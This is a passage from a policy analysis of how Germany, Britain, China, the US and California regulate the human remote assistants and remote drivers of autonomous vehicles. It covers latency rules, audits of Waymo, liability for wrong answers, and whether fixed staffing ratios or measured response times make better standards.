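Germany has separate laws for people who supervise autonomous vehicles and people who drive remotely. The supervision law took effect in July 2021 and its detailed regulation a year later, according to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024). These rules require a technical supervisor for each vehicle that operates without a driver. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but does not drive.

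The law also requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres. The federal motor transport authority, the KBA, can obtain these records and calculate how often vehicles needed approval. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to providing a request rate, though the count does not show whether the supervisor was right.

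Germany has allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025 under a separate ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). The ordinance is a five-year trial that ends on 30 November 2030. The remote driver must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper, and have held a European Economic Area or Swiss licence for that type of vehicle for three years. Both the driver and the workstation must be in Germany. The driver may control only one vehicle at a time and must take a breath test before the shift, and a system must check that the driver is paying attention.

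The vehicle may not exceed 80 km/h. The ordinance also sets a limit of 0.2 seconds on total delay, which includes the time for a camera image to reach the screen and for a command to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes. If the delay is longer, the driver does not have to stop but must slow down to

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2/delay in seconds

At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay increases to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 64 km/h so that the car still travels only 4.4 metres during the delay. If the delay persists, the system repeats the calculation from the lower speed. Read literally, this would slow a car with a permanently slow connection to 51 km/h, then 41, and so on until it was barely moving. This is stricter than the simulator evidence supports, since drivers coped fairly well with a delay of about 0.37 seconds in the 2019 experiment.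 But the simulated roads had no other traffic, and caution is reasonable in a trial.

The ordinance also comes close to the criterion that Brettin and colleagues proposed several months after it took effect. It requires a remotely driven vehicle to detect a lost connection and stop on its own, without endangering others and in as safe a place as possible. The authorities must check this under real conditions in the area where the vehicle will operate. This is stricter than a definition that accepts any stable stop.

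Germany's remote-driving ordinance requires unusually useful records. The vehicle's keeper must log latency throughout each remote drive. For near misses, crashes, lost connections and emergency stops, the vehicle must store data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the event, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must receive the data immediately. The KBA may share non-personal data with universities and other research institutes. Each keeper must also have independent researchers evaluate the service and deliver a final report 36 months after registration. The ordinance does not require anyone to publish that report, which seems a missed opportunity because the trial is meant to inform later law.

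### Britain, China and the US Congress

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility on organisations. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. Either organisation commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot schemes for taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

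The Act leaves the details of the operator's duties, such as staffing and training, to later regulations. It also requires the government to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform. Whether that report will help outsiders assess remote operation depends on what data the regulations make companies collect.

In trial guidelines of December 2023, China's transport ministry allowed fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff in designated areas, with at least one person for every three vehicles. Outsiders could not tell from this ratio, which has since been loosened, how often the staff had to help or how quickly they did so.

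When the seven companies answered Senator Markey in early 2026, no US federal standard covered remote operators of road vehicles. Two House bills would create national rules for automated driving and restrict what states can regulate. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a safety case, and the AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in 2025, covers driverless trucks. Requiring a safety case nationally would help states that require nothing, but California would be worse off if this replaced its response times and stuck-vehicle reports without providing similar data.

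### The audit of Waymo

In 2023, the industry group AVSC published a voluntary best practice for remote assistance, which separates assistance from remote driving. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and how Waymo manages its safety case.

For the safety case, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that Waymo follows its own procedures. For remote assistance, they inspected a site over several days and found that Waymo's practices matched the AVSC guidance, according to EVMagz. Waymo's chief safety officer called the audit a fundamental part of the company's safety strategy, so Waymo probably commissioned it. The public accounts report the auditors' conclusions and outline their method, but include no error rate or response times.

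An audit like this can establish that a company trains its agents, keeps records and follows its procedures. But an audit against the AVSC guidance also rests on the guidance's assumption that assistance is not safety-critical. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus, two months after the announcement, is a reason to question that assumption, though one error does not show that the auditors misjudged Waymo's procedures.

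In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had confirmed its programme for first responders met industry standards. By then, Waymo had trained more than 15,000 first responders. A year later, its hotline failed during the San Francisco blackout. The assessment may have been right about Waymo's training and emergency protocols, but it evidently did not guarantee enough capacity for a citywide emergency.

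Auditors could measure error rates as well as check procedures. They would take a random sample of recorded sessions, decide on the right answer without seeing the agent's, and compare the two. If they found no errors in 3,000 sessions, they could rule out an error rate above about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Reviewing each session for 30 seconds to a minute would take 25 to 50 hours in total, which is modest for a company of Waymo's size. Rare but dangerous questions, such as those about school buses, would need a separate sample.

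The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators ask whether a company has passed a safety case audit by qualified independent auditors. That question would make audits harder to avoid. The public would learn more than the result only if regulators also required the auditors to publish their measurements.

The table shows what each instrument reveals, and to whom.

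| Instrument | Request rate | Wrong answers | Response times | Surge capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 rules | Not reported | Only if police notice a violation | Described to the DMV, possibly redacted for the public; dispatchers can time the hotline | DMV sees how the company sets staffing |
| German technical supervision | KBA can count approved manoeuvres | Not reported | Latency only | Not reported |
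| German remote driving | KBA can count remote drives | Near misses and crashes go to the KBA | Latency only | Authorities check that there are enough drivers |
| China's staffing ratio | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Number of staff only |
| AVSC best practice and Waymo's audit | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### Who answers for a wrong reply

Suppose a remote assistant wrongly says that a school bus has no active signals, and the car drives past the bus and hits a child. The assistant gave the answer, but the employer trained the assistant and set the workload, and the manufacturer designed the question and the software that accepted the answer. The employer is often also the manufacturer, but Waymo uses outside vendors, which adds another party.

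The law is clearest for remote drivers. Under the German ordinance, a remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver while controlling it or when they should be controlling it, and the vehicle's insurance must cover their liability. GDV, the German insurers' association, criticised the draft ordinance for describing the workstation's interface too generally. It warned that remote drivers could be held responsible for the consequences of a badly designed interface, and wanted the ordinance to name existing ergonomics standards as a minimum. The final text does not include the standard GDV suggested. The Nogales crash supports the insurers' concern, because the console's design made the pilot's error easy to make.

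When a remote assistant is involved in a traffic violation, the law mostly holds the company responsible. Texas law, which applied to the Austin school bus, treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when police enforce traffic rules. In California, notices of alleged traffic violations go to the manufacturer. If someone is injured, a civil court could still examine whether the assistant was negligent, and employers usually have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work.

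Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver, and suggests that a Waymo could count as a Level 2 vehicle for the few tens of seconds while it asks for help. At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and must be ready to intervene at once. A remote assistant who sees a short video and has no brake pedal can't do this, so calling them a driver would give them a duty they can't fulfil. Koopman's argument works better as a criticism of the system. If the assistant's answer decides whether a car passes a school bus, the law should treat that answer as safety-critical, regardless of who counts as the driver.

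Blame for a crash can fall on an individual. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver on board later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was there to watch the road and could have braked. A remote assistant usually isn't assigned to watch the road and can't brake, so prosecuting one for an honest mistake would be much harder to justify.

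The company should normally be held responsible for a remote assistant's error. It chooses the wording of the question, the images, the time allowed and whether the car acts on a single reply, so it can do the most to prevent similar errors. Personal penalties still make sense for an assistant who works drunk or deliberately gives a false answer. The Law Commission of England and Wales similarly advised in 2023 that a remote driver should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

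Injured people also need to know who to seek compensation from, especially when vendors are involved. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the owner or manager of a fully driverless vehicle pays first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The victim does not have to prove whether the fault lay with the vehicle's question to the remote operator, the operator's answer or the software.

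### Staffing ratios or measured performance

A fixed staffing ratio is easy to enforce, because an inspector can count people and vehicles without relying on the company's performance data. It also prevents a company from cutting staff before it has shown that its software needs less help. But it can require many more staff. At one person for every three vehicles, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, instead of about 70.

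A ratio also produces very different waits in fleets of different sizes. Suppose each vehicle needs an operator 4 per cent of the time, the upper figure Cruise gave, and each request takes 30 seconds. With one operator for every 20 vehicles, the queueing model used earlier gives these results:

| Vehicles | Operators on duty | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 200 | 10 | 6 seconds |
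| 1,400 | 70 | 0.1 seconds |

A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles that keeps waits short in a small fleet would leave a large fleet with many idle operators. It would also give companies little reason to make their vehicles need less help, since they would have to pay the same number of people anyway. Remote driving is an exception because it takes a person's full attention, so Germany's fixed limit of one vehicle per driver suits it.

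The alternative is to set a standard for the result, such as answering 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. A company could meet it with more staff, better software or fewer vehicles. But a monthly percentage would hide the failures that matter most. In the earlier surge example, a fleet normally sends 112 requests a minute, or about 4.8 million in 30 days. About 8,400 requests arrive during the half-hour surge and the half hour it takes to clear the queue. Even if the company answered all of those late, it could report answering 99.8 per cent of the month's requests on time.

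The standard should therefore apply to the worst hour as well as the month as a whole, and count requests that nobody answered. It would also need to limit wrong answers, or companies could meet the time limit by hurrying their operators. All these figures come from the company, so a regulator would need access to the raw logs. Germany already requires companies to send some event data directly to the authorities, so such a duty is practical.

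The dispute over local licences is about both competence and enforcement. Certificates for each type of task are probably better evidence of competence than a licence, but companies set the tests for them. A regulator could fix this by writing and marking its own test, based on recorded scenes from the streets where the fleet operates.

Location matters more for enforcement. Police can question a remote driver in the same country, and inspectors can visit the workstation. The Law Commission recommended banning remote driving from abroad until there are international agreements to enforce the law. The argument for a ban is weaker for remote assistance if the company is responsible for its agents' mistakes, because the regulator can restrict the company's permit wherever the agents are. The regulator would still need the right to inspect foreign control rooms and interview the staff there.

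A regulator could use a drill to test whether a control room can handle a surge in requests, which neither a licence nor an ordinary month's response times would show. The company would send recorded requests to its operators at several times the usual rate, and observers would measure how long the answers took and how many were wrong. The company would have to run the drill at a quiet hour and keep enough operators free for the real fleet. The drill should also include calls to the emergency hotline, because the queues for requests and hotline calls grew at the same time in San Francisco.
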